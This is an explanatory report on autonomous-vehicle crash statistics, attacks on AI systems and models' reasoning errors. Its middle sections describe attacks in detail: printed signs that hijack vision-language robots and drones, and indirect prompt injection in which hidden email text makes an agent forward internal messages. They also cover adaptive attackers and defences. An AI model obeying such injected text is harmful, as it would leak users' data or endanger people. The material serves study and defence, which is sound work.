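Tesla's 12 can't be compared directly with Waymo's figures because the rows count different things. Driverless companies have to report many small bumps that people would never mention to the police.

To deal with this, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving highly automated cars from several companies for *Rise of the machines* (2026), the paper behind the IIHS results. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash, and judged that 22% were at least possibly reportable. They admit the method is subjective, but two of the three researchers had to agree on each case.

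If the same 22% applied to Tesla's 24 crashes, about five would be reportable, or 2.6 per million miles, which is below the human rate of 4.0 and about twice Waymo's. If all 24 were reportable, Tesla's rate would be three times the human rate. The two rates would match if eight of Tesla's crashes, or a third, were reportable. The true share is probably above 22%, because NHTSA raised its reporting threshold in June 2025 and recent reports should include fewer scrapes. Tesla's crashes would have to be classified in the same way to determine it.

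Injuries are a fairer measure in principle, but Tesla has driven too little for a useful comparison. Motorhead mentions one injury crash without a monitor. If that was the only one, Tesla's rate is 0.5 per million miles, slightly lower than Waymo's 0.67, but with a single crash the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 2.8.

Tesla's own claim has the same problem. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports that Tesla's AI chief cited that record in July 2026, putting the distance at more than 380,000 miles. Motorhead counts three driverless crashes in each month from May to July, so Tesla must not count most of them as notable. A clean record over 380,000 miles is encouraging but not remarkable, because at the human injury rate in Waymo's table, a driver would have a 24% chance of covering that distance without an injury crash.

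Motorhead's headline claim that the robotaxis have become less safe is also doubtful. By the time of Tesla's announcement, there had been six to nine driverless crashes, or one per 42,000 to 63,000 miles. The other 15 to 18 happened later, over roughly 1.6 million miles, or one per 90,000 to 110,000 miles. If the two mileage figures are comparable, the crash rate fell, and the number of crashes rose because the fleet drove much more.

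Serious crashes are so rare that only a very large fleet drives enough miles to estimate their rate. If a service has no such crash in N miles, the 95% upper confidence limit on its crash rate is about 3/N. Tesla would therefore need about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that its cars beat the human rate of 0.21 per million miles, and about 300 million to show that they match Waymo's 0.01.

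### Why the rates cannot settle the argument about sensors

Even if Tesla's rate turned out to be twice Waymo's, the missing lidar would be only one possible reason.

People still play a larger part in Tesla's service than in Waymo's or Zoox's. Motorhead found five Tesla crashes in which a remote operator was driving, and none in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. In one crash in July 2025, the automated system didn't move the car forward, so a remote operator took over and drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 miles an hour (Electrek, 2026). That crash belongs in Tesla's total, but it is weak evidence of how well the cameras detect obstacles. Remote operators may also have prevented crashes, and Tesla doesn't disclose how often they intervene.

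Supervision distorts the figures for privately owned Teslas even more. Motorhead reports that Tesla advertises nine times fewer major collisions for FSD than for human drivers. But an FSD car has a person in it who is supposed to catch its mistakes, so the figure reflects the performance of the person and the software together. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) criticized "serious statistical problems" in Tesla's safety data.

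Crash and injury rates also vary by city. Waymo's injury rate is 0.52 per million miles in Austin and 0.86 in Los Angeles, even though its cars carry lidar in both cities. The human benchmark varies far more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The IIHS study found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco, and 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. Electrek describes Tesla's driverless service as operating at low speed in small areas of Texas, so a fair comparison would need data from the same streets at the same hours.

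Speed also affects which crashes are counted. Teoh and colleagues judged 18% of the crashes on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less to be at least possibly reportable, compared with 44% on roads with limits above 45. Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways.

Waymo uses detailed maps of its operating areas, whereas Musk has called high-definition maps a mistake. If a Waymo slows down for a hidden junction because the junction is on its map, lidar isn't the reason it slowed. Waymo's and Tesla's software also differs, including in how cautiously it drives when it is uncertain.

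The way crashes are reported also distorts the record. US companies must report crashes but not miles, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. It counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, whose cars also had lidar, but could not turn them into a rate. Tesla kept the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes hidden until May 2026. External sensors can make a car's record look worse, since a light bump may break an expensive lidar and raise the damage above the reporting threshold. Teoh and colleagues tried to ignore such damage when they classified crashes.

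Waymo's large advantage over human drivers also doesn't measure the value of lidar. Human drivers can be drunk, drowsy or distracted, as IIHS president David Harkey pointed out. A camera-only computer doesn't have these problems either, so it might avoid many of the same crashes.

A much better test would compare cars from one maker that differ only in their sensors. Tesla's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone comes close, although its software changed at the same time. In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for its tests in poor visibility before and after that switch, and for any comparisons between configurations. If Tesla ran such tests and NHTSA publishes the results, they will be better evidence of the value of a second sensor than any comparison of Tesla's taxis with Waymo's.

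## Written words taken as commands by robots and computer agents

Stickers on a traffic sign fool software by making it misread the sign. A model that handles language can also fail by reading the words in a scene correctly but giving them too much weight.

### Labels that changed what a model recognized

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a piece of paper with the word "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP, a network that matches images to descriptions, classified the apple as an iPod. CLIP had learned from pictures and captions on the internet, where a word visible in a picture usually agrees with the caption. Training therefore rarely penalized the network for relying on written words over an object's shape.

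*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes several later attacks that misled vision-language models in similar ways. One group disrupted models' answers by placing words at random in an image. Another used a second model to write the misleading text and a sentence supporting it. The SceneTAP method also chose where in the scene to put the text. All of these attacks changed what a model reported about a picture, but none targeted a machine that moves.

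### How a sign can act as an instruction

A robot that runs on a vision-language model receives a written task, such as choosing a safe roof to land on, together with images from its camera. Burbano and colleagues write this as

y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p))

The tokenizer f_t turns the written task p into lists of numbers, and the vision encoder f_v turns the image I into lists of the same kind. The language model f_l processes them together and produces the output y, for example "land on the left roof".

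If the image contains a sign, the numbers from f_v can also encode its words. The operator's words and a stranger's words then reach the language model through the same channel. The formula does not mark which words have authority, so the model has to learn that in training.

A conventional sign reader is less exposed because it can only output signs from a fixed list. A poster might be mistaken for one of those signs, but it cannot give the car any other order. A vision-language model can respond to any sentence it can read, which is also why engineers want to use one for unusual situations.

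### The CHAI experiments

CHAI is short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", where embodied AI means AI-controlled robots, drones and vehicles. CHAI uses a computer search to find signs that work across many images of a scene. It assumes an attacker who knows the robot's task and can query the model but cannot see its internal workings.

They tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL2.5 8B, on three tasks. In the landing task, the model picked a roof for a drone's emergency landing. In the driving task, a research system called DriveLM answered a chain of questions about a street photograph before choosing an action. In the tracking task, a system called CloudTrack looked for a described vehicle in drone images.

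The team also used a small robotic car. They put a second robot directly in front of it, so the correct command was to stop, and placed a printed sign on the second robot or to one side. The table shows how often each model gave the output the attacker wanted. The first three rows come from images that the search had not used.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
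|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Robotic car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The effect on GPT-4o is large in every row. The effect on InternVL is less certain, because it often gave the attacker's answer even with no sign in view. In the driving task, the sign raised the rate of that answer by only 18 points, and the rates with and without the sign each have a margin of error of about 15 points. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability on new images to its better reading. If they are right, models become easier to mislead as they get better at reading, unless they also learn which text to discount.

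Some published figures differ from these. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* gives rates of 68.1% for drone landing and up to 95.5% for tracking. The paper's tables show highest rates of 72.8% and 92.5% for those tasks, on images the search had used.

The researchers also let a simulated drone complete its landing, with a choice between a clear roof and one covered with debris. Without a sign, it always chose the clear roof. When the debris-covered roof had a sign reading "Safe to land", the drone chose that roof in 92% of runs.

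### Belief, obedience and the colour of a sign

The written explanations from GPT-4o, the robotic car's model, suggest that it had detected the danger. It described the robot in front and the risk of a collision if the car moved forward, then concluded from the sign that moving forward was safe. A model's explanation is only weak evidence of what produced its answer, but these explanations are consistent with the result.

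"Safe to land" is a false claim about a roof rather than an order. In the tracking example, the words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian car were a false label, much like the one on the apple. Even the robot's sign, which was worded as an order, appeared in GPT-4o's explanation as evidence that the way was clear. The experiments therefore mix two mistakes, obeying text from a stranger and believing it. A defence that blocks only commands would not stop false labels from misleading the system.

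The meaning of the words does not fully explain the results. In one driving scene with pedestrians crossing, DriveLM correctly stopped despite a sign reading "Proceed", but it drove on when the same word appeared in slightly different colours. A driver who understood the sign would treat both versions alike, so the model was also responding to surface features.

In the landing task, GPT-4o followed well-chosen words with a plain appearance 25.5% of the time. When the search also optimized their appearance, the rate rose to 72.8%. Poorly chosen words worked only 6.3% of the time even with an optimized appearance, so wording mattered more than appearance. Legibility may partly explain why appearance had an effect. Alvaro Cardenas, who co-led the work, told UC Santa Cruz that the team is still trying to understand why the models' answers vary.

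Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so a bystander may not understand a sign that the model follows.

### What the experiments mean for cars

The headline of The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* goes further than the evidence. DriveLM and the robotic car are research systems, and nobody tested a production car. The street scenes were photographs, and the robotic car drove in university corridors. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the rates may not apply to current models.

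The robot test also lacked a control with a blank sheet in the sign's place. For the runs without an attack, the researchers removed the sign and whatever was holding it. Some of the increase could therefore come from having any sheet of paper in view, but wording had an effect in the other tasks, so this is unlikely to explain much of it.

Removing all text from the camera image would stop these attacks, but the robot would then miss stop signs. Burbano and colleagues (2026) point out in their conference slides that an agent has to work out which signs are legitimate, and that legitimate signs can move. They suggest training models to ignore written commands, or adapting the provable defences developed for stickers. They have not tested either idea against CHAI.

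A distance sensor that cuts power to the wheels would be a simpler protection for the robotic car. It would have prevented the crash whatever text was on the sign, because the model's command sent the car forward into a solid obstacle. It would not help the drone in the tracking task, where the false label concerned a car's identity, which a distance sensor cannot measure.

### Prompt injection in software agents

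Given a task, a language agent that uses a browser or a computer repeatedly calls a tool that fetches a page or takes a screenshot, adds the result to the text it already has, and chooses its next action based on all of it. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places an instruction in the material the tool returns, and the agent follows it. The attacker never needs access to the conversation. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues and Liu and colleagues with introducing and systematizing this form of attack.

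Anthropic gives an example in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the testing and safety document it published with the model in September 2026. An attacker sends an email with hidden text asking for the last month of internal messages. When a user asks an agent to summarize the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and forwards the messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without knowing who uses an agent.

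Anthropic notes that every web page, embedded document, advertisement and script is a possible route for an attack. An agent that works from screenshots also reads pop-up windows, so an attacker may reach it through an advertisement on a legitimate site. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds uploaded files, code repositories and responses from other tools to these routes.

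Injection can also undo protections that don't involve AI. Since 1995, browsers have followed the same-origin policy, a rule that stops one website from reading another's data. An agent that works across several sites for its user can carry data between them. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington study of seven browsers with built-in agents. In four of them, an injection on one page could make the agent read data from other sites.

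### Success rates in 2026

The largest public test was a competition with 464 participants, reported by Dziemian and colleagues (2026) in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Of more than 271,000 attempted attacks, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. All 13 models were vulnerable, with attack success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The attackers could see the whole conversation, which real attackers usually cannot. Robustness depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability.

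*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, found a higher average failure rate, 19.6%. GPT-5 failed in 26.3% of runs and the later GPT-5.4 in 12.6%, but the small GPT-5-Nano failed in 8.4%, so more capable models are not necessarily safer.

The latest models do much better in their makers' tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the success rate of indirect injection fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. Claude Fable 5.1 did similarly well on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan runs with attacks from public competitions. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, so the Fable 5.1 results are not for its newest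 model.

The number of attempts matters because an attacker needs to succeed only once, as with a false traffic sign. GPT-6 Astra's rate of 0.21% would give an attacker an 88% chance of at least one success in a thousand independent attempts, but real attempts are not independent, since an email that fails on one copy of a model will probably fail on the next. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, attacks on a Claude model controlling a screen succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt. If attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 95% after 16 tries, but it was only 78.6% after 200, so some scenarios must have resisted every attempt.

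Fable 5.1 was much more robust in the September version of this kind of test. With 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker succeeded in 2 of 14 scenarios.

### Training a model to rank its sources

One defence is to train the model to rank instructions by their source, with the developer's above the user's and both above anything in a web page or file. This training needs a large supply of attacks, which OpenAI generates with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. OpenAI reports that in a test against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

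The training works better against users who try to override the developer than against commands in outside material. TechRepublic reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of indirect ones. A likely reason is that the agent has to use the outside material. To summarize an email, for example, it must separate information from instructions within the same passage.

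Other kinds of attack could succeed more often than OpenAI's low rates suggest. GPT-Red supplied attacks for both the training and the internal tests, so GPT-6 Astra may have learned to resist mainly the kinds of attack GPT-Red produces.

Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". It cites Nasr and colleagues (2025), whose adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence, got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Gray Swan built an adaptive attacker for coding agents and trained it on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. The table compares Anthropic's results for this attacker with those for fixed attacks, and shows how large the difference can be.

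| Model | Fixed attacks: success within 15 attempts | Adaptive attacker, coding: share of attempts that succeed | Scenarios broken within 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 56.9% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 86.9% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 90.9% | 40 of 40 |

These attackers could practise on the test itself and fail repeatedly without anyone noticing, which real attackers usually can't do. The rates therefore don't predict how often real attacks would succeed, but they show that a model can resist almost every known attack and still fail against most attacks designed for it. The Decoder had reported that Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, and its headline suggested that the model might have solved the problem. The 90.9% comes from coding, so it doesn't contradict the browser result, but it makes the headline look premature.

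Fable 5.1's 56.9% attack success rate came entirely from requests that were passed to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's system does this when a filter flags a request for dangerous cybersecurity content, which happened to about 64% of the requests in the adaptive test. Nearly nine in ten of those attempts succeeded, while none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself did, so the filter made the system more vulnerable to these attacks.

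The zero for Fable 5.1 is encouraging, but the filter sent the attacks that looked most like hacking to the older model, and those may also have been the strongest. Measuring Fable 5.1's own resistance would require running all the attacks with the filter off.

### Separating untrusted text by design

According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that such attacks can probably never be completely ruled out, because language models cannot reliably distinguish legitimate instructions from malicious ones. Some developers therefore try to make safety depend less on the model's judgement.

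PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes spotlighting, a method Microsoft uses to mark outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request. An attacker can still look for wording that makes the model ignore the marks. Spotlighting was one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

The second method, FIDES, uses information-flow control, which enforces a rule outside the model. Software labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is also labeled untrusted. The software can block certain actions whenever untrusted data could have influenced them. In the email example, the agent could read the message and write a summary, but the software would block it from forwarding mail afterwards, however persuasive the hidden text was.

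Better wording doesn't help an attacker get past such a rule. The attacker would have to find mislabelled data or a harmful action that the rule allows. The success rates above don't cover this kind of defence. Testing it would require looking for those gaps instead of trying thousands of phrasings.

The rule conflicts with many useful tasks that require an agent to act on outside text. If a user asks an agent to pay the invoice that arrived this morning, the amount and account number come from an untrusted email. The software must either refuse or make an exception, which an attacker could exploit with a forged invoice. A robot faces the same problem with a stop sign, which it has to obey even though a stranger put it there. The rule also cannot keep false information out of a summary.

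### Checking before the agent acts

An agent can also ask the user before it spends money, deletes files or sends private data. Ordinary software should fill in the actual recipient and amount shown in the question, because a hijacked model could describe the action misleadingly. In the public competition, an attack counted only if it also met criteria for concealment, so a user who relied on the agent's own account could have missed any of the 8,648 successes.

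People also stop reading approval requests that they see too often. Suppose a coding agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious. The user would see a malicious request about once in 200 days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. VentureBeat cites the software developer Simon Willison, who considers it unfair to expect people without technical training to spot injections. The adaptive tests of Claude included no human approver, so they don't show how many attacks an attentive user would stop.

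Anthropic has moved much of the checking to software. In its "auto mode", probes inspect material before the model acts on it, and a classifier blocks dangerous actions. In a browser test, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 29 of 1,100 attempts without these safeguards and in none with them. With only 1,100 attempts, the true success rate with the safeguards could still be about 0.3%. Testers had also developed the attacks against an older model, so nobody had adapted them to auto mode.

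The probes alone cut the adaptive coding attacker's success rate from 56.9% to 12.8% against Fable 5.1 and from 90.9% to 18.2% against Opus 5. That would help a great deal against an attacker with only one attempt. But with 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios for Fable 5.1 and all 40 for Opus 5.

Anthropic argues that an attack on auto mode has to defeat the probes and the classifier independently. The two check different things, but an instruction that closely resembles the user's own task could get past both. In a coding project, for instance, a request to install a harmful package may look much like a request to install a useful one. Getting past both layers this way would be a common-cause failure, and measuring how often it happens would require an adaptive attacker trained against both together.

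Asking the user to approve an action works only if the action can wait. A payment can wait a minute for approval, but a drone making an emergency landing may have only seconds, and a driverless car approaching pedestrians has even less time.

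## Familiar wording and familiar images that override the facts

A language model can also make mistakes when nobody is trying to mislead it. If a question closely resembles a famous one, the model may answer the famous one instead, even though the wording has changed.

### A riddle without its trick

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, spends three days there and leaves on Friday, and the listener has to explain how. The usual answer is that his horse is named Friday. If the riddle is changed so that the cowboy leaves on Monday, the dates are consistent with a three-day stay. There is nothing to explain, and an answer about a horse is wrong.

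Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 pairs like this one for *The Riddle Riddle* and gave them to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and to 100 people.

| | Original riddles answered correctly | Altered riddles answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Of the models' errors on the altered riddles, 90.8% involved looking for a trick. Memorizing the originals seems to be part of the reason. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models did better on the original riddles they could recite, but worse on the altered versions of those riddles.

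The comparison somewhat favours the people, because they had unlimited time and the models answered without extended reasoning. The gap had already appeared in models from late 2024 and early 2025, which *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions. Accuracy was nearly perfect on the classics and dropped sharply on the altered puzzles.

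Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that looking for a trick is sensible, since text that looks like a riddle almost always contains one. That would be a good excuse if the altered wording were unclear, but "Monday" is clear. The user may have misquoted the riddle, in which case a helpful answer would cover both versions.

### The car-wash question

Suppose someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. For almost any other errand, 50 metres would be too short a distance to be worth driving.

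*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash back to a Mastodon post of 15 February 2026, in which all four chat assistants recommended walking. Four days later, Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, published a larger test, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Asked once, 11 of the 53 models chose driving, the correct answer. Asked ten more times, five models were right every time, 15 were right sometimes and 33 were never right. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

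Of 10,000 people who had to choose between the same two answers, only 71.5% correctly chose driving, about the same rate as GPT-5's seven out of ten. Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car* reports a later poll of 35 models, in which 22 chose walking and 12 chose driving.

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model has considered where the car is. In Wunderlich's first run, a model called Sonar chose driving because walking burns calories, and producing food to replace them causes pollution. It made the same argument in the next ten runs but chose walking each time.

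Li and colleagues examined how models weigh the distance against the need for the car. They used seven openly available models whose output probabilities they could read directly, and calculated

score = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that treated the car as a requirement would have a negative score for the car wash at every distance.

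No model behaved this way. The car-wash scores fell with distance much as the coffee-shop scores did, but were lower by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model. The need for the car therefore counted as one more reason to drive, which a short distance could outweigh. Six of the seven models recommended walking to a nearby car wash and switched to driving only when it was between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away.

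The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got the question right because it leaned only weakly towards walking. Its score was +0.9 even for coffee 10 metres away. Subtracting its average shift of 2.5 gives −1.6, or about a 17% chance of answering "walk".

### Testing the question with and without the catch

Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions to separate models that apply the hidden requirement from models that simply prefer the cautious answer. In each pair, a small edit removes the requirement. For example, someone who goes to the car wash to buy a gift card can leave the car at home. Human raters checked that each edit reversed the best answer.

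The table shows how often some of the ten tested models chose the cautious action, such as driving. An ideal model would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second.

| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

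Claude Opus 4.6 looks perfect in the first column, but it also chose the cautious action in nearly a fifth of the cases that didn't call for it. The raters' figures are inflated because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which the raters agreed.

In these results, the model versions available in July 2026 mostly handled hidden requirements well, except when an object had to be at the destination, such as the car at the car wash. In those cases they chose the right action 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average model chose driving only 46% of the time.

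### Numbers that invite a calculation

Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. How many does he have? The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because small kiwis still count. Subtracting the five gives 185. OpenAI's o1-mini got this problem wrong, according to *DIMSUM* (2025).

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) added irrelevant clauses to school arithmetic problems. A single clause could cut accuracy by up to 65%, according to the summary in Golsefid's *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026). Golsefid also tested newer models on 100 of the underlying problems. GPT-4o-mini still failed when the text contained irrelevant material, while Gemini 2.5 Flash handled it well.

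The number in the clause accounts for only part of the drop in accuracy. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) compares clauses that suggest an operation with purely descriptive clauses containing the same number. The descriptive clauses lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points, and the suggestive ones by about 10. Descriptive clauses without a number had no measurable effect. Li and colleagues found a similar result with their everyday questions, where a remark about the colour of a couch changed the July 2026 models' choices by at most 2.3 points.

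Models have more trouble when the whole task is impossible. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 1,145 requests that surround an impossibility with prices, times or quantities. Examples include carrying water in a slotted spoon and buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and refused in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%, and the weakest model in 8.8%. Wu and colleagues kept only requests that had made a strong model fail, so these rates do not apply to ordinary conversations.

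The models often had the relevant knowledge. GLM-5.1 pointed out the impossibility but complied anyway in 44.0% of cases, and it refused in 27.1%. When the researchers took such cases from four models and asked about the physical fact by itself, the models answered correctly more than 90% of the time.

Claude Opus 5, a newer model, had similar difficulty in October 2026. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) describes a test of the model on 20 flawed mechanics problems and 20 valid counterparts. Opus 5 solved 18 of the valid problems and rejected none of the flawed ones. After the researchers stated a physical rule that the text had left implicit, it solved all the valid problems and rejected five flawed ones. The study counts the other 15 as accepted, although 13 of those replies said the situation was infeasible. For someone who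 reads the whole reply, that warning is much better than a confident wrong number, but software that extracts only the final answer would miss it.

### Extra legs and extra stripes

Models that process images can make the same kind of error. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, added a leg to pictures of animals and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and altered flags, chessboards and other familiar images. Five leading models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about the unaltered subjects correctly. On the altered images, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and about three quarters of their answers matched what the picture would normally show. Their accuracy on the animals' legs was only 2.12%.

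Two later studies addressed similar questions. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) includes a counting test of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. In *CounterCount* (2026), Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues made 554 pairs of pictures, such as a normal rabbit and one with four ears, and tested 16 models with reasoning modes off.

| Study | Tested | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
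| Vo and colleagues | Average of five models | 100% | 17.1% |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There* | GPT-5 | 93.2% | 15.1% |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There* | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.1% | 19.5% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | People | 98.9% | 97.5% |

Alzahrani and colleagues may have found higher scores on altered pictures because their models were better, their pictures were easier, or both, since the studies used different images. The gap between models and people is much easier to interpret, because both answered the same questions. Poor counting cannot explain most of that gap, because the models gave the usual number in 77% of their errors on altered pictures, and ordinary miscounts would have varied more.

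When Alzahrani and colleagues removed something, such as one of an animal's four legs, the models wrongly gave the usual number 64% to 67% of the time, compared with 22% to 36% when the researchers added something.

### Ordinary figures that models call illusions

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, drew the same figure with lines of obviously different lengths, and made versions of nine other famous illusions that likewise removed the illusion. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini treated most of these ordinary pictures as illusions, and nearly all of them when the question called the picture a visual illusion.

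Newer models do better when the question is precise. For *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) drew 300 new images based on 25 illusions and collected 460,800 answers from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. When the question asked for the physical fact, such as which line was actually longer, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. Haiku gave it 13% of the time without reasoning and 3% of the time with reasoning.

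When the question asked how the picture looked, the models gave the illusory answers again. Those answers are often correct, since the lines do look unequal to people. But Watanabe also drew versions without the features that cause the illusion, and the models still gave the illusory answer for five figures. One was the Kanizsa triangle, in which three notched discs seem to mark the corners of a triangle. When the notches face outwards, people see no triangle, but the models reported one 90% to 100% of the time.

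When Watanabe gave lines or discs a real difference in size, the arrowheads and other misleading features were absent. This made the task easier than Ullman's, so Watanabe's test is not a direct repeat of it.

### Why the expectation wins

The log-odds rule for combining evidence helps explain these errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one Adidas logo in 10,000 has four stripes, so the starting log-odds of four stripes are about −4 in base 10. If the software would mistake three clear stripes for four only once in a million pictures, seeing four adds 6. The total is +2, or a 99% probability of four stripes. But if the software gives the same clear view a weight of only +3, the total is −1, and three stripes remains more likely, at 91%.

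A strong expectation, such as that a dog has four legs, is useful when a picture is blurred or a bush hides a leg. A model makes an error when it gives that expectation the same influence even though the evidence is clear. Training rarely corrects this because nearly every photographed dog has four legs.

At the painted wall, the expectation and the picture both suggested an open road, and the system neglected geometric evidence, such as how the picture grew as the car approached. With the four-striped logo, the model's answer follows the expectation even though the picture contradicts it.

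Several experiments support this explanation. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the part of a model that processes images, and it recovered the number of legs 95.26% of the time. The correct count was available, much as Qwen's internal representations contained the right depth order when its answers did not. Removing the backgrounds of the altered pictures raised the models' average accuracy by 21 points. When Alzahrani and colleagues made the subject harder to recognize by blurring everything except the parts to be counted, accuracy rose by 4.3 points. Replacing a word such as "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models' expectation came mainly from recognizing the picture.

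### Whether reasoning and checking help

Longer reasoning greatly improves accuracy on some tasks. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that when six models counted letters in words, accuracy rose from 80.3% without reasoning to 99.3% with a high level of it. A model can spell out a word and count one letter at a time, so each step adds information it can use.

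The gains on altered pictures were much smaller. When Alzahrani and colleagues turned on the reasoning modes of four models, accuracy rose by 3.8 points on average. Warning the models that some pictures had been edited raised average accuracy across all 16 by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. In Vo and colleagues' tests, asking models to double-check had only a marginal effect. Longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40% on some questions, but accuracy fell again once the reasoning went beyond a certain length.

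Tools such as cropping and zooming can give a model a better view. With these tools available, o4-mini's accuracy rose only from 23.2% to 25.1%, partly because it used them for less than a third of the questions. It was more accurate when it spent longer using them.

Extra training can also help, though perhaps only with the particular error it targets. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) describes training small models to count legs on computer-drawn animals. One model's accuracy on altered animals rose from 0% to as much as 34.6%, but the gains on other altered subjects were smaller and less consistent.

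A prompt that helps a model answer the car-wash question can fail when it is part of a longer prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering. Its score, measured over 20 trials, rose from 0% to 85%. The follow-up *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 100% over 100 trials with the same instructions alone, but only 0% to 30% when they were part of a long prompt like those companies use in products.

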